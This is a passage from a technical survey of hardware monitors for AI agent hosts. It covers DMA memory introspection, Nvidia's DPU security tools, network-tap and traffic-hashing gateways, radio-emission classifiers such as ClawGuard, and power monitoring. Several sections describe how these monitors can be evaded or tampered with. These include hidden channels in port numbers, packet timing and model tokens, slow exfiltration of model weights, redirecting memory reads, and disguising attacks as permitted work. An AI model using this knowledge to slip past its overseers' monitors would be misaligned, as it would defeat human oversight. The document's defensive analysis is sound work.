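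To catch rootkits of that kind, a monitor has to interpret the data. One of Moon's later prototypes does this for hidden kernel modules. When a new module joins the list, the monitor waits 30 milliseconds and checks the list again. If the module is no longer there, the monitor checks whether its code is still in memory. The code should be gone if the kernel removed the module properly, so if it remains, the module has probably been hidden.

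### Adding a record of disk activity

LO-PHI, by Spensky and colleagues, combined memory reading with a tap on the disk. One programmable circuit board read memory by DMA. Another sat between the motherboard and the disk, copied every command and sent the copies to a separate analysis machine. Software on that machine rebuilt the file operations from the raw disk traffic and used Volatility, an open-source forensics tool, to interpret the memory.

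LO-PHI's developers designed it for a malware laboratory, where they could reset a machine, record its state, run a suspicious program for at least three minutes and record its state again. They first tested it on their own rootkit, which hid its files and processes. The memory images revealed the hidden process, its open network connection and the altered system calls.

They then analysed 213 malware samples without reading the accompanying descriptions of their behaviour. They identified 46 that tried to collect data and send it out, which the descriptions confirmed. Two samples stood out because they seemed to be sending data over a connection reserved for email. The disk record showed that these two had also read the files in which Firefox stores passwords and certificates, although Firefox was not running. Searching for similar reads led to the other 44.

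A verifier could use the same reasoning on an agent host to look for reads of files that no declared skill needs. In the running example, a disk tap would probably record the attacker's command reading through the folder, but it might miss the one file that the agent had just opened, because the operating system would still have a copy in memory and would not read the disk again. Spensky and colleagues acknowledge that malware could create a file, run it and delete it before anything reached the disk.

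Reading all of a machine's memory also takes time. At LO-PHI's rate of 14 MB per second, reading 1 GB takes more than a minute, and the contents change during the read. Spensky and colleagues say this rarely caused them trouble. But reading a terabyte of server memory would take more than five minutes even at 3 GB per second, a speed they cite as possible for this type of connection. A monitor for a busy server therefore has to read selected structures in memory instead of all of it.

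Zhou, Zhang and colleagues avoid the extra card in a later design, *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine*, which checks the host's integrity using a co-processor that Intel already builds into its machines. But the verifier then has to trust Intel's co-processor as well as the monitoring software.

### What Nvidia's DPU reads, compares and blocks

Nvidia sells a version of this approach for data centres. Its DOCA Argus software runs on its BlueField DPUs. Mitchell (2026) reported on 1 June, in *NVIDIA adds security features to Vera BlueField-4 STX*, that the company was introducing security features for storage systems used by AI agents. They included Argus and two tools that can block activity, DOCA Vault and DOCA Flow.

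A technical post from NVIDIA describes how Argus works. Argus identifies the version of the Linux kernel on the host and selects a matching memory map. It then uses direct memory access (DMA) to read selected parts of memory and determine the host's processes, open files and network connections. It compares these with a list of what each container (an application packaged with the files it needs) is expected to run, checking hashes of the program files and details such as command-line arguments. Argus raises an alert for anything suspicious, such as an unexpected process or a command shell.

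Vault controls access to files. The DPU presents network storage to the host as if it were a local drive, so every request passes through the DPU. Vault uses information from Argus to identify the process that made each request, then allows or refuses it. Flow lets developers program the DPU as a firewall that can block connections the operator's policy does not permit, even if their contents are encrypted.

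In the running example, these tools would give the operator three chances to stop the theft. Argus should raise an alert if the container is never supposed to run a shell. If the agent has a shell tool, the shell is expected, and an alert would depend on how tightly the operator had restricted its commands. Vault could stop the archiving program from reading the folder if the folder is on storage that the DPU controls. Flow could block the connection to the outside server.

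The first two checks depend on memory that an attacker with kernel control can alter. The attacker could run the archiving code inside a process that already has permission to read the folder, so the request would appear permitted to Vault. NVIDIA's post does not explain how Vault would handle this. The network check is harder to evade because, if the DPU is the host's only network connection, the archive has to pass through it no matter what the host's memory contains.

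Sentry, which Nvidia announced in September 2026, applies the same separation to agents specifically. It runs on a BlueField-4 DPU, separate from the processor that runs the agent. Gulf News describes Sentry as the second layer of a larger platform. The first layer, OpenShell, is software that isolates each agent and gives it no permissions by default.

According to Hardwareluxx's *Neue Hardware-Sicherheit soll KI-Agenten kontrollieren*, Sentry analyses communication between agents, language models and outside services. It can take into account an agent's identity, its permissions and the applications in use. If it finds a breach of the operator's rules, it can block access or cut off the agent's communication. The operator can also add specialised AI models to look for unusual behaviour.

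Nvidia says that Sentry quarantines threats in milliseconds, "even if the host is compromised". Gulf News and Hardwareluxx both attribute the speed to Nvidia, and neither reports its own test. Hardwareluxx describes it as the time needed to enforce a measure, which doesn't establish how long detection takes or how many attacks go undetected. Detection time matters because an 800-gigabit connection, the top speed Nvidia gives for enforcing its policies, can carry 100 MB in a millisecond. A quarantine triggered by an alert may therefore come after a small archive has left, though a rule that blocks an unlisted destination can stop the first packet.

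NVIDIA's post does not give the product's detection rate or false-positive rate on agent workloads. Both would help in judging the product, preferably measured in an independent test in which the attacker controls the host's kernel. NVIDIA claims that threat detection is up to 1,000 times faster than "software-only agentless approaches", but does not name the products or the test behind that figure.

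Gulf News points out that even a perfect Sentry would enforce only the rules it had been given. Hardwareluxx notes that Nvidia supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that monitors them. This may not trouble an operator who trusts Nvidia and is worried about its own agents. An outside inspector has a bigger problem, because the operator under suspicion writes Sentry's rules.

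### Whether attackers can tamper with the DPU

NVIDIA claims in its post that "attackers cannot tamper with or bypass BlueField-enforced infrastructure security policies". The claim depends on the DPU's separation from the host, but an attacker may be able to reach the DPU another way.

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium showed that an attacker who controls the DPU can read and change the host's memory, in research that CNN reported and Scripps News carried. Eclypsium altered a language model's weights this way on an Nvidia platform, and the model then told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The company said the attack took less than a minute. The attacker generally needs access to a network that leads to either the DPU or the baseboard management controller, a small computer that administrators use to manage a server remotely. Certain security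 settings also have to be off.

An Nvidia spokesperson replied that the scenarios were hypothetical and contained nothing the industry did not already know, and that strong memory access protections could block the attack. Eclypsium said the protections depend on how operators configure and use them, and that it was working with Nvidia to make them effective. Two outside experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks.

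Nvidia's reply is fair in that Eclypsium did not show that a compromised host can take over a properly configured DPU. But the company's original claim is still too broad, because Eclypsium showed that the DPU gives an attacker another way into the host, where they can change memory as well as read it. An agent that can reach the management network may be able to attack its own monitor. Earlier in 2026, the security researcher HD Moore had disclosed several vulnerabilities in management controllers that could provide such a route.

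### Protections that also shut out the monitor

This memory protection is usually an input/output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit between devices and main memory that decides which addresses each device may read or write. It can stop a hijacked network card from reading the whole machine's memory, but it can also stop a monitor from doing so. Spensky and colleagues note that an IOMMU set to block such access would have made LO-PHI's memory reader useless. They could turn it off because they owned the laboratory machines and wanted to infect them. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, IOMMU protection is off by default in BIOS settings, which helps both monitors and attackers.

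On a production host, a sensible compromise is to give the DPU read-only access to the structures it needs. However, the host's kernel normally sets the IOMMU's rules, so an attacker who controls the kernel can withdraw that access. The verifier can at least treat the resulting failure as an alarm. Worse, the attacker can redirect the DPU's reads to a clean copy of the memory, and the monitor would then report a healthy host. To prevent this, a component more privileged than the kernel has to control the IOMMU, and the verifier has to trust that component too.

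Memory encryption creates a similar conflict. If an agent runs in a trusted execution environment, a DPU outside it either gets unreadable data or has its reads blocked. The DPU may still be able to inspect the rest of the host, but it cannot list the processes inside the protected area unless software there cooperates. An operator therefore has to choose between hiding the agent's memory from everyone outside and letting an independent processor inspect it, unless they can find a way to admit the monitor as a trusted device.

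### What a network tap records when traffic is encrypted

A passive network tap needs no access to the host's memory. On a fibre-optic cable, the tap is an optical splitter. The host's software cannot turn the splitter off, but it can be used only to observe traffic, not to block it.

Encryption hides the contents of a message but not its destination, because routers need the address to deliver it. The tap can therefore record the address at each end of a connection, along with the size and time of every packet. Suppose the agent's email is 20 KB and the stolen archive is 50 MB. On a one-gigabit line, the archive takes at least 0.4 seconds to send, and it appears as a large burst to an unfamiliar address shortly before the email. Other actions leave much less evidence in the traffic record, or none.

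| Attacker's action | What a tap on the host's cable records |
|---|---|
| Sends the archive to an outside server | A new address and about 50 MB of outgoing data |
| Hides the archive in requests to a remote language model | More data than usual to a permitted address |
| Sends the archive at 1 KB per second | A faint connection that lasts about 14 hours |
| Packs the folder into an archive on a local disk | Nothing |
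| Deletes or alters local files | Nothing |
| Trains a model on the host's own GPU | Nothing, if the data and results stay on the host |

A tap at the edge of a data centre covers many machines, but it misses an archive that the attacker copies to another machine in the same building.

### The Oxford gateway

In an April 2026 paper from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Cankaya and colleagues proposed a traffic-hashing device that serves as a gateway at the edge of a data centre. They prefer to place it just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming messages, so that it can hash readable contents. If the internal links are encrypted too, the device hashes the encrypted data, and the operator stores the keys for later.

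An ordinary tap would leave an operator many ways to hide a message. Each new connection has a port number, for example, and the sender can often choose it. Choosing between port 5000 and port 5001 conveys one bit, and at 1,000 connections per second this adds up to about 10 MB a day. The gateway therefore does more than copy traffic:

1. It replaces port numbers and similar fields with random values. The operator and the verifier each commit to a secret number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.
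2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets can also carry a message.
3. It hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends only the hash to the verifier. Both sides record when it arrives.

The comparison with declared work comes later. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token, the short unit of text a language model produces. If one reply takes 120 packets and the next takes 70, the first hash covers all of the first reply and the first 30 packets of the second. If the verifier picks that hash, the operator has to supply both prompts and both replies. A separate facility reruns the prompts, rebuilds the 150 packets and checks that they produce the same hash. After enough successful checks, the verifier can conclude that the cluster had little time left for anything undeclared.

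Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing the originals from a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would take at most about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

The method suits a model's replies because a computer can reproduce them almost exactly from the same prompt and settings. It works less well for an agent's other traffic, such as visits to web pages that have since changed or emails to colleagues, which the verifier cannot reproduce by rerunning a calculation. For this traffic, the verifier would have to rely on a list of permitted transfers. The hashes and timestamps would still prevent the operator from changing its account of what data left the building and when.

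Even a model's replies can carry some hidden data, because the check has to tolerate small numerical differences between runs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still be hidden this way. A fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per GPU, an agent host with eight GPUs would need almost three days to leak the 50 MB archive. Making the model's calculations exactly repeatable would reduce this leakage, and Cankaya and colleagues point to recent software that comes close.

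So far, Cankaya and colleagues have built only a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A single 100-gigabit link is more than 2,500 times faster. Most of the parts exist separately, including equipment that rewrites packet headers at 100 gigabits per second and the programmable network taps that stock exchanges use to timestamp trades. Nobody has shown that these parts work together against an operator who is trying to cheat. The team thinks a small group could build a demonstration in a few months, using one server to run a model, one gateway and one server to check the results.

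## Sensing radio emissions from the host

When an attacker packs a folder into an archive on a local disk, a network tap records nothing, but the processor and memory emit weak radio signals that a receiver a few centimetres from the case can record. Working out what the machine was doing from these signals is much harder than recording them. Nearly all the evidence on whether this can be done for agent hosts comes from ClawGuard, a monitor that Gan and colleagues described in May 2026.

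### Why a working computer gives off radio signals

A processor contains billions of transistors that switch on and off. Each switch charges or discharges a tiny capacitance, which takes a short pulse of current. The usual approximation for the power that switching uses is

*P* ≈ *α* · *C* · *V*² · *f*

where *C* is the capacitance of the circuits that can switch, *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. The activity factor, *α*, is roughly the share of those circuits that switch in each clock cycle. Software affects *α* directly. A program that keeps the arithmetic circuits busy switches more of them than a program waiting for a server to reply, so it draws more current. Changing currents produce changing magnetic fields, and the wires, circuit-board tracks and cables that carry them act as unintended antennas.

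Software also affects *V* and *f*, because the operating system slows the processor and lowers its voltage when there is little to do. If a program doubles *α* at a fixed voltage and frequency, power doubles. If the operating system responds by raising the clock from 1.0 to 1.8 GHz and the voltage from 0.8 to 1.0 volts, power rises by a further factor of 2.8. A receiver may therefore pick up a change in clock speed more strongly than the work that caused it, which mattered a great deal for ClawGuard.

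Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage*, explain how the work leaves its mark on the signal. A processor core draws current at every tick of its clock, which produces a steady emission at the clock frequency. Different instructions draw different amounts of current, so they change the strength of that emission, much as a voice changes the strength of an AM radio signal. A loop that repeats every *T* seconds makes the strength rise and fall regularly, which adds peaks on either side of the clock frequency at

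*f*clk ± *n* / *T*, for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on

The Arduino Uno, a small hobbyist computer, has a 16 MHz clock. A loop that takes 20 clock cycles repeats 800,000 times a second, so its peaks nearest the clock frequency are at 15.2 and 16.8 MHz. If an attacker adds one cycle to the loop, it repeats about 762,000 times a second, and both peaks move 38 kHz closer to the clock frequency, which a cheap receiver can measure.

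Few programs are perfectly regular. According to Bae and colleagues, a loop whose timing varies slightly produces broad bumps instead of sharp peaks, and irregular work produces a wide hump with few distinctive features around the clock frequency. An agent's database query or file backup mixes many kinds of work, so a large part of its signal probably has this wide, indistinct shape.

A monitor can record the signal with a software-defined radio, a receiver that digitises a slice of the radio spectrum and leaves the rest of the processing to a computer. The user chooses the slice's centre frequency, called the carrier. The radio records pairs of numbers, known as IQ samples, that together capture the signal's strength and phase. The sampling rate sets the width of the slice. Each ClawGuard radio records 20 million pairs a second and so covers about 20 MHz. At one byte per number, a 20-second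 recording takes up 800 MB.

Software then cuts the recording into short segments and calculates which frequencies are present in each. Shorter segments make the timing of a signal more precise but unavoidably make its frequency less precise.

### Earlier monitors for small, repetitive devices

Much of the early defensive work was on devices too limited to run security software. DARPA's *Leveraging the Analog Domain for Security* (LADS), a completed US military research programme, held a meeting for prospective bidders in October 2015. The programme aimed to separate the monitor from the device it protects, and to determine from radio emissions, sound, power use or heat which function or even which instruction the device was executing.

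*EDDIE* (2017) describes a monitor that records the peaks produced by loops during normal execution and later flags execution whose peaks differ. *Watch Me, but Don't Touch Me!* (Han, Etigowni and colleagues, 2017) presents Zeus, a monitor for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run equipment in power grids and factories. A poster on the same system, *Contactless Control Flow Monitoring via Electromagnetic Emanations*, reports 99% accuracy on various control programs.

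*EMMA* (Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues, 2019), which LADS partly funded, made the problem easier by choosing what the device would run. A verifier sends an Arduino a random challenge, which the Arduino must use to calculate a checksum of its own memory. The verifier uses a small probe 10 cm above the board, connected to a $30 software-defined radio, to check that the calculation starts on time and that each pass through the checksum loop takes the right number of cycles. An attacker who has altered the memory can return the correct checksum only by doing extra work, which either moves the peaks in the radio spectrum or delays the start.

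Sehatbakhsh and colleagues ran four kinds of attack ten times each, and the monitor detected all of them without flagging any of the ten clean runs. That is too few clean runs to measure a low false-positive rate, but the sensitivity is impressive, since one extra instruction in the loop triggered detection.

They also repeated the check every hour for a day. False alarms rose sharply after the second hour because the Arduino's clock had drifted and the peaks had moved with it. The remedy was to express each peak's position as a fraction of the current clock frequency:

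(*f* − *f*clk) / *f*clk

This correction eliminated the false alarms. Gan and colleagues cite EMMA alongside systems that tell desktop applications apart. But EMMA checks one purpose-built routine on a simple chip, so its accuracy is a poor guide to how well a receiver can recognise ordinary software.

*AuthEM*, by Yilmaz, Khan and colleagues, compares emissions from the electronic control units in cars with recordings from trusted units. Bae and colleagues monitored a Raspberry Pi 4B, a credit-card-sized computer whose four processor cores emit overlapping signals. They placed a probe over each core and trained a model only on recordings of four permitted tasks, including encryption and a small neural network. They then ran an unapproved file search on each core in turn.

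The monitor achieved an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.995 on every core. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen unauthorised reading higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The result is encouraging for the declared-work claim because the model needed no examples of attacks, but the conditions were very favourable. The Pi ran four known tasks at a fixed clock speed of 600 MHz. Each probe had to be in exactly the right place, and mapping the chip to find those places took about ten hours. Bae and colleagues exclude laptops and other general-purpose machines from their intended targets and do not consider processors that change their clock speed. Most agent hosts are general-purpose machines with processors of this kind.

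### How ClawGuard reaches a verdict

Gan and colleagues put two HackRF One software-defined radios about 2 cm from a laptop running OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. The equipment cost around $1,500. One radio was meant to pick up processor activity and the other memory activity, because OpenClaw's skills differ in their mix of the two.

1. Choose a carrier frequency for each radio from the calibration runs. A good processor frequency has a large difference *P*cpu − *P*idle between the power received during processor-heavy work and at idle. A good memory frequency has a large difference *P*ram − *P*idle for memory-heavy work and responds little to the processor.
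2. Record the host, for 20 seconds in the attack experiments.
3. Cut the recording into half-second windows, with a new window starting every quarter of a second. A 20-second record yields 79 overlapping windows. A malicious command may last only a second or two, and an average over the whole record would bury it.
4. Reduce each window to 320 numbers, called features. They describe how much energy there is at different frequencies, the shape of the spectrum, the timing of bursts and how the signals from the two radios vary together.
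5. Correct for drift. For each feature, the software subtracts the average for that recording session and divides by the standard deviation. It then removes any straight-line relationship with temperature, which a separate sensor measures, and keeps the 65 to 80 features that best separate the classes in the training data.
6. Use a random forest of 500 decision trees to label each window as background, normal work or an attack.
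7. Combine the window labels into a single verdict on the record, by majority vote or by comparing a combined score with a threshold.

ClawGuard takes a median of 18 milliseconds to classify a record once the features are ready, but it can't start until the 20-second recording finishes. In the running example, it might report that someone had stolen the folder, but probably too late to stop the archive from being sent out.

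The two radios together produce almost 7 TB of raw data a day. Gan and colleagues estimate that extracting the features as the data arrives cuts storage to about 50 GB a day, which also leaves less raw signal from which a thief could recover details of a model running on the host.

Drift is a serious problem in these recordings, which Gan and colleagues collected in cycles, each a pass through a list of skills. In a set of 16 skills, the features carried about 18 times more information about which cycle a recording came from than about which skill was running. If the training and test data had included recordings from the same cycle, the classifier could have scored well by recognising the room temperature or the background radio noise. The team therefore trained the classifier on all but one cycle, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each cycle.

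### The headline result and the 1.8 GHz channel

The main collection has 12,232 records of 16 legitimate skills and 22 attack skills, totaling about 7.82 TB. Gan and colleagues report their best result, an AUC of 0.9945, on 11,800 records, of which 1,650 were attacks and 10,150 were normal. At the threshold they selected, ClawGuard detected every attack and flagged 1.16% of the normal records, or about 118. With a stricter threshold that kept false positives to 1% or less, it still detected about 99% of attacks.

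These figures are remarkable for two hobbyist radios beside a laptop, but they depend heavily on a channel that was partly measuring something else.

For the main collection, the team tuned the radios to 1.8 GHz and 105 MHz, expecting the first to follow the processor's clock and the second to follow the memory. They later surveyed every frequency from 1 to 3,000 MHz and found a problem with 1.8 GHz. When they fixed the processor's clock speed, the readings at 1.8 GHz were nearly the same whether the laptop was idle or busy. Normally, a part of the operating system called the governor raises the clock speed when there is work to do and lowers it when there is not. A receiver tuned to the top clock speed gets a stronger signal when the governor selects that speed than when it selects another.

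The classifier relied most on features from around 1.8 GHz, and its AUC fell substantially when Gan and colleagues removed them. Clock speed rises when the host works harder, but it contains little information about what the work is. An attacker with kernel control can also change it.

The source of the records is also partly unclear. Each of the original laptop collections that Gan and colleagues describe individually contains either legitimate skills, recorded for 8 seconds each, or attacks, recorded for 20 seconds. The attack collections are much too small to account for 1,650 attack records, and Gan and colleagues do not explain which sessions the rest came from. If the normal and attack records came from different sessions, differences between the sessions could have helped the classifier tell them apart. Leaving out one cycle at a time would not entirely prevent this, although the drift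 correction should reduce it.

A smaller experiment on the original frequencies gave weaker results. Four versions of the window-based detector detected between 83% and 86% of attacks. Overall accuracy was 93% to 94%, but the detector correctly identified only 14% to 25% of background records. Gan and colleagues present these results as support for cutting records into windows, but do not explain why the same approach reached 100% detection in the larger test. The version without temperature correction scored exactly the same as one version with it.

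### Results on remeasured frequencies

The first frequency survey had two faults. The governor could change the clock speed, and the memory-heavy program put too little load on the memory for its signal to stand out. For the second survey, Gan and colleagues fixed the clock speed and loaded the memory with a large sorting task. The strongest memory signal rose from 4.3 to 7.1 decibels above idle (from about 2.7 to 5 times the idle power). They chose to monitor the processor at 80 MHz and the memory at 800 MHz, then recorded a new set of attacks over 10 cycles lasting 98 minutes in total.

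On these frequencies, ClawGuard detected 90.3% of attack records and raised false alarms on 30% of background records. These results cover only the 14 attack classes that remained after the team filtered the recordings by their event markers.

Gan and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of 88.3%, but that figure is much less informative than it looks because the three percentages imply that about 90% of the records were attacks. A monitor that flagged every record would therefore have had an accuracy of about 90%. The half-second windows provide better evidence. The classifier labelled 83.6% of them correctly, whereas flagging every window would have been correct only for the 66% that were attacks. The new frequencies therefore carry useful information, though far less than the headline result suggests.

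Performance also varied widely between cycles. Three cycles had no errors at the record level. In three others, the classifier labelled every background window as an attack. Gan and colleagues describe false alarms as the conservative way for a monitor to fail, since no attacks are missed. That is true of a single record, but people stop investigating alarms that are usually wrong, and on a busy host even the 1.16% rate from the main test could produce many false alarms a day.

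A bigger gap is that the new recordings contain attacks and idle periods but none of the 16 legitimate skills, so they can't be used to measure the false-positive rate for ordinary agent work. A verifier needs to distinguish a malicious shell command from a legitimate file backup, which is harder than distinguishing it from an idle laptop.

### Why recognising individual skills is so difficult

To check the sequence claim, a monitor has to recognise each skill as well as detect that something is wrong. Gan and colleagues measure this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the records given a label that really belong to it) with recall (the share of the records that belong to a label that receive it):

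F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare skill counts as much as a common one. The table gives results from this and other difficult tests. The chance levels for macro-F1 are approximate.

| Test | Result | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Tell 3 selected skills apart | Macro-F1 of 0.894 | 0.33 |
| Tell 16 skills apart | Macro-F1 of 0.146 | 0.06 |
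| Tell 22 classes apart on a Raspberry Pi | Macro-F1 of 0.082 | 0.05 |
| Detect attacks as anomalies, without attack examples | AUC of 0.44 to 0.58 | 0.5 |
| Train on normal and attack records from separate collections | 0 of 11 attacks detected | |

The 16-skill result is better than guessing but of no practical use for reconstructing a workflow. Comparing the skills in pairs helps explain why. Of the 120 possible pairs, 12 gave an F1 above 0.80 and 37 gave an F1 below 0.55. A software build was easy to distinguish from log compression (F1 of 0.956), while a database analysis was indistinguishable from video streaming (F1 of 0.435). Gan and colleagues attribute this to skills that use the processor, memory and disk in similar ways, which makes their radio signals overlap even when their purposes differ.

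A verifier can make the task easier by monitoring only a few, very different skills, as in the three-skill test, but errors still accumulate over a workflow. If a monitor recognises each skill correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all four skills in the running example right in only 66% of honest runs. If the alarm threshold *δ* is strict enough to catch one inserted skill, about a third of honest runs will set off the alarm.

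### Failure on a second host

Gan and colleagues also ran the attack skills on a Raspberry Pi, with the radios tuned to 248 and 800 MHz. They could not reliably tell the 22 classes apart, and 14 of them had an F1 of zero. When they trained the classifier on one run and tested it on part of another, the macro-F1 was zero.

The test had only 155 usable records, or about seven per class, and it changed the host and the frequencies at the same time. Gan and colleagues reasonably treat it as a stress test and not as a measure of the system's accuracy. It does not rule out the method working on a Pi, but the laptop is still the only machine on which ClawGuard has worked. The team also acknowledge that the monitor has limited ability to transfer to other devices or days without recalibration.

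A sensor aimed at one component may transfer better to other hardware. In *What's Your NIC Whispering?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) fixed a magnetic probe next to a USB network adapter attached to a machine that was serving a blog. They recorded one-second traces of ordinary browsing and seven kinds of hostile traffic, such as flooding the server with requests or scanning it for open ports. A neural network distinguished the eight classes with a macro-F1 of 80.7%. On four other models of adapter, the same network's average macro-F1 was 69.5%. Retraining it with a tenth of the training data available for each new adapter raised the average to 79.4%.

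This suggests that recalibrating a monitor for each machine may be necessary but fairly easy. The comparison with ClawGuard is loose, though. Wang and colleagues kept the same probe, amplifier and laboratory throughout, and they had thousands of traces, while the Pi test had 155. Their results also depended on a clean signal. Adding artificial noise with a hundredth of the signal's power made little difference, but noise with a tenth of its power reduced macro-F1 to 39%.

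For the attack in the running example, a probe on the network adapter would add little to a network tap, which directly records the archive's destination and size. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier to recognise hostile traffic aimed at the host and did not test it on stolen files leaving the host. The probe could still be useful where an operator cannot install a tap.

### Detecting attacks the monitor has never seen

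A verifier checking the declared-work claim may have no examples of the attack, and so may have to rely on anomaly detectors, which look for readings unlike the bulk of the normal data. Gan and colleagues tried three standard anomaly detectors in ClawGuard, and all performed close to chance.

They explain that the legitimate skills are so varied that many attack windows resemble one of them. Bae and colleagues' monitor succeeded with a similar approach because its four permitted tasks had narrow, stable signatures and each core had its own probe. Anomaly detection may therefore work for an agent host with a short, fixed list of jobs, but nobody has tested that with a receiver outside the case.

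ClawGuard's successful detector instead learned from labelled attacks. Each test left out one cycle rather than one type of attack, so the classifier had usually trained on other recordings of the same attack skills. The 100% detection rate therefore applies to repeats of known attacks. Rahman and Tajdari withheld whole families of evasion from training, but Gan and colleagues report no such test.

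In the cross-collection experiment, Gan and colleagues trained a classifier to separate normal records in one collection from attack records in another. It was 99.3% accurate but detected none of the 11 attacks. If the test included those attacks and all 1,529 records in the normal collection, a classifier that never raised an alarm would get 1,529 out of 1,540 right, which is also 99.3%. Anyone assessing a monitor should therefore ask for its detection rate and false-positive rate separately, not just its accuracy.

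### What Gan and colleagues did not test

Gan and colleagues have not yet tested the comparison of whole skill sequences at scale. A proper test would need complete workflows, both honest and hijacked, including some with omitted or reordered skills. A detector trained to identify malicious activity has no obvious way to detect a missing validation step, or an email sent before the step that was supposed to check it.

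The prototype also relied on event markers from the host, which a deployed monitor could not trust. In the running example, suppose the attacker's shell command takes 3 seconds. Of the 79 windows in a 20-second record, 11 fall entirely within the command. A majority vote over the whole record needs 40, so it would miss the attack even if the classifier labelled all 11 correctly. Lowering the threshold to 11 would cause false alarms, because on the remeasured frequencies the classifier wrongly flagged a quarter of background windows, or about 20 in an average quiet record. The vote is much easier if markers identify the 3 seconds when the command ran.

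The out-of-band schedule that would replace the markers can show when a declared skill should run, but not when a command an attacker has secretly inserted will run. It may also be inaccurate for declared skills, because an agent often waits an unpredictable time for a reply from the language model or a website. The monitor would then have to search the entire recording for activity that does not belong.

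In all of ClawGuard's successful tests, the receiver was beside a single laptop. In a server rack, it would also pick up emissions from neighbouring machines. Gan and colleagues leave tests with several machines and in other environments to future work. They did not test an attacker who knows about the receiver, and they acknowledge that work designed to resemble a permitted skill may go undetected.

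## Measuring supply current and facility power

A current sensor fits around one cable and responds mainly to the current in that cable, so it largely avoids the interference that a radio receiver would pick up from neighbouring machines. But it records only how current changes over time, and very different programs can produce similar traces.

Researchers have measured power at the wall outlet, on the wires inside a computer's case, on a GPU's supply cable and, in simulation, on the feed to a whole data centre. The older studies looked for malware, while the 2026 AI studies distinguished training from inference or estimated the amount of computation. None of the studies identified an agent's tool calls, so nobody has shown that a power sensor can detect the extra shell command in the running example.

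### Power monitoring for malware

Hospitals own machines that run ordinary versions of Windows, but some manufacturers forbid installing antivirus software on them. In *WattsUpDoc*, Clark, Ransford and colleagues (2013) looked for malware on such machines by measuring the current they drew from the wall outlet. They tested a compounder, which mixes liquids for intravenous feeding, and a substation computer, which controls industrial equipment. They put a 0.1-ohm resistor in the outlet, in series with the device, and measured the voltage across the resistor 250,000 times a second. By Ohm's law, a device that draws 0.5 amps produces 50 millivolts across that resistor, and malware that raises the current by a tenth adds 5 millivolts.

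Their software cut the recordings into 5-second pieces and reduced each piece to 18 numbers, such as its average, its spread and the energy in ten frequency bands. Classifiers trained on normal and infected examples labelled more than 98% of pieces correctly on the substation computer and more than 94% on the compounder. For malware missing from the training data, accuracy fell to 91.3% and 84.2% respectively. Clark and colleagues compare these last figures with the 55% detection rate of a commercial antivirus product, but accuracy and detection rate are different measures. The figures for known malware may be too high, because pieces of the same recording could be in both the training and the test data.

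The method suits these devices because they do a few repetitive jobs. Clark and colleagues assume that it is impractical to work out a general-purpose computer's full state from its power use, and they exclude attackers who design malware to evade power analysis. In earlier work, however, Clark, Ransford and Fu pointed out that newer computers use less power when idle, which makes any activity easier to see.

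An agent host is usually more like an office computer than a compounder. In *Malware Detection on General-Purpose Computers Using Power Consumption Monitoring*, Hernández Jiménez, Nichols and colleagues (2017) fitted sensors to four groups of supply wires inside a Dell desktop. They recorded its power consumption while a script left the machine idle for a minute and then opened ten browser windows. They did this before and after infecting the machine with either the Alureon rootkit or its variant Pihar. They repeated the procedure three times for each rootkit and compared the graphs by eye.

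The 12-volt wires to the motherboard were the most useful. When the machine was idle, they carried visibly more power after infection in two of the three Alureon recordings and all three Pihar recordings. With the browser windows open, the increase was visible in only one of the three Alureon recordings. The separate wires that feed the processor showed no clear difference, which the researchers had not expected.

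Hernández Jiménez and colleagues tested two related rootkits on one desktop, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that malware "undoubtedly leaves a detectable signal". They describe only comparisons between a clean machine and an infected one, so they do not show how often two clean recordings would differ as much. They also warn that the variety of work on a general-purpose computer will increase false positives.

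### Giving the host a known program to run

A verifier can reduce this variety by choosing what the host runs during the measurement, as EMMA did when measuring an Arduino's radio emissions. *POWERALERT* (Fawaz, Noureddine and Sanders, 2017) proposes an external box that measures the current to the processor while the host checks its own kernel.

1. At a random moment, the box sends the host a newly generated program, a random number and a list of kernel memory addresses.
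2. The host pauses its other tasks and runs the program, which hashes the contents of those addresses.
3. The host returns the hash, and the box compares it with the value that a clean kernel would produce.
4. The box checks that the current passed through the expected levels and stayed at each for the expected time.

On the test machine, the processor drew 0.87 amps when idle, 2.34 amps while loading the program and 1.58 amps while hashing. An attacker could keep a clean copy of the kernel and redirect the program's reads to it, which would give the right hash. But this adds at least four instructions to every pass through the loop, so the hashing takes longer. The host cannot falsify the timings because the box gets them from the current. The box's predictions were accurate to about 5 microseconds.

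Each check covers very little memory. In one configuration it reads 2,331 bytes out of about 200 MB, or roughly one part in 90,000. If a rootkit changes a single location and never hides, the chance that *n* checks will find it is

1 − (1 − 1/90,000)ⁿ

Checking once a minute for ten days gives about a 15% chance of finding the rootkit, and reaching a 95% chance takes about six months. A rootkit that changes more locations would be easier to find. Fawaz and colleagues consider slow detection acceptable because they expect attackers to stay for months or years. They simulated the attacker and the monitor, and do not report a detection rate against real rootkits. In the simulation, an attacker trying to stay hidden had to stop its malicious activity up to 70% of the time.

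The design assumes that the machine is clean when the box learns the machine's normal current, and that the attacker doesn't change the processor's speed, although an attacker with root access can often do so in software. Like Copilot, PowerAlert checks only parts of the kernel that should never change, so it would miss the shell command in the running example if the attacker left those parts intact.

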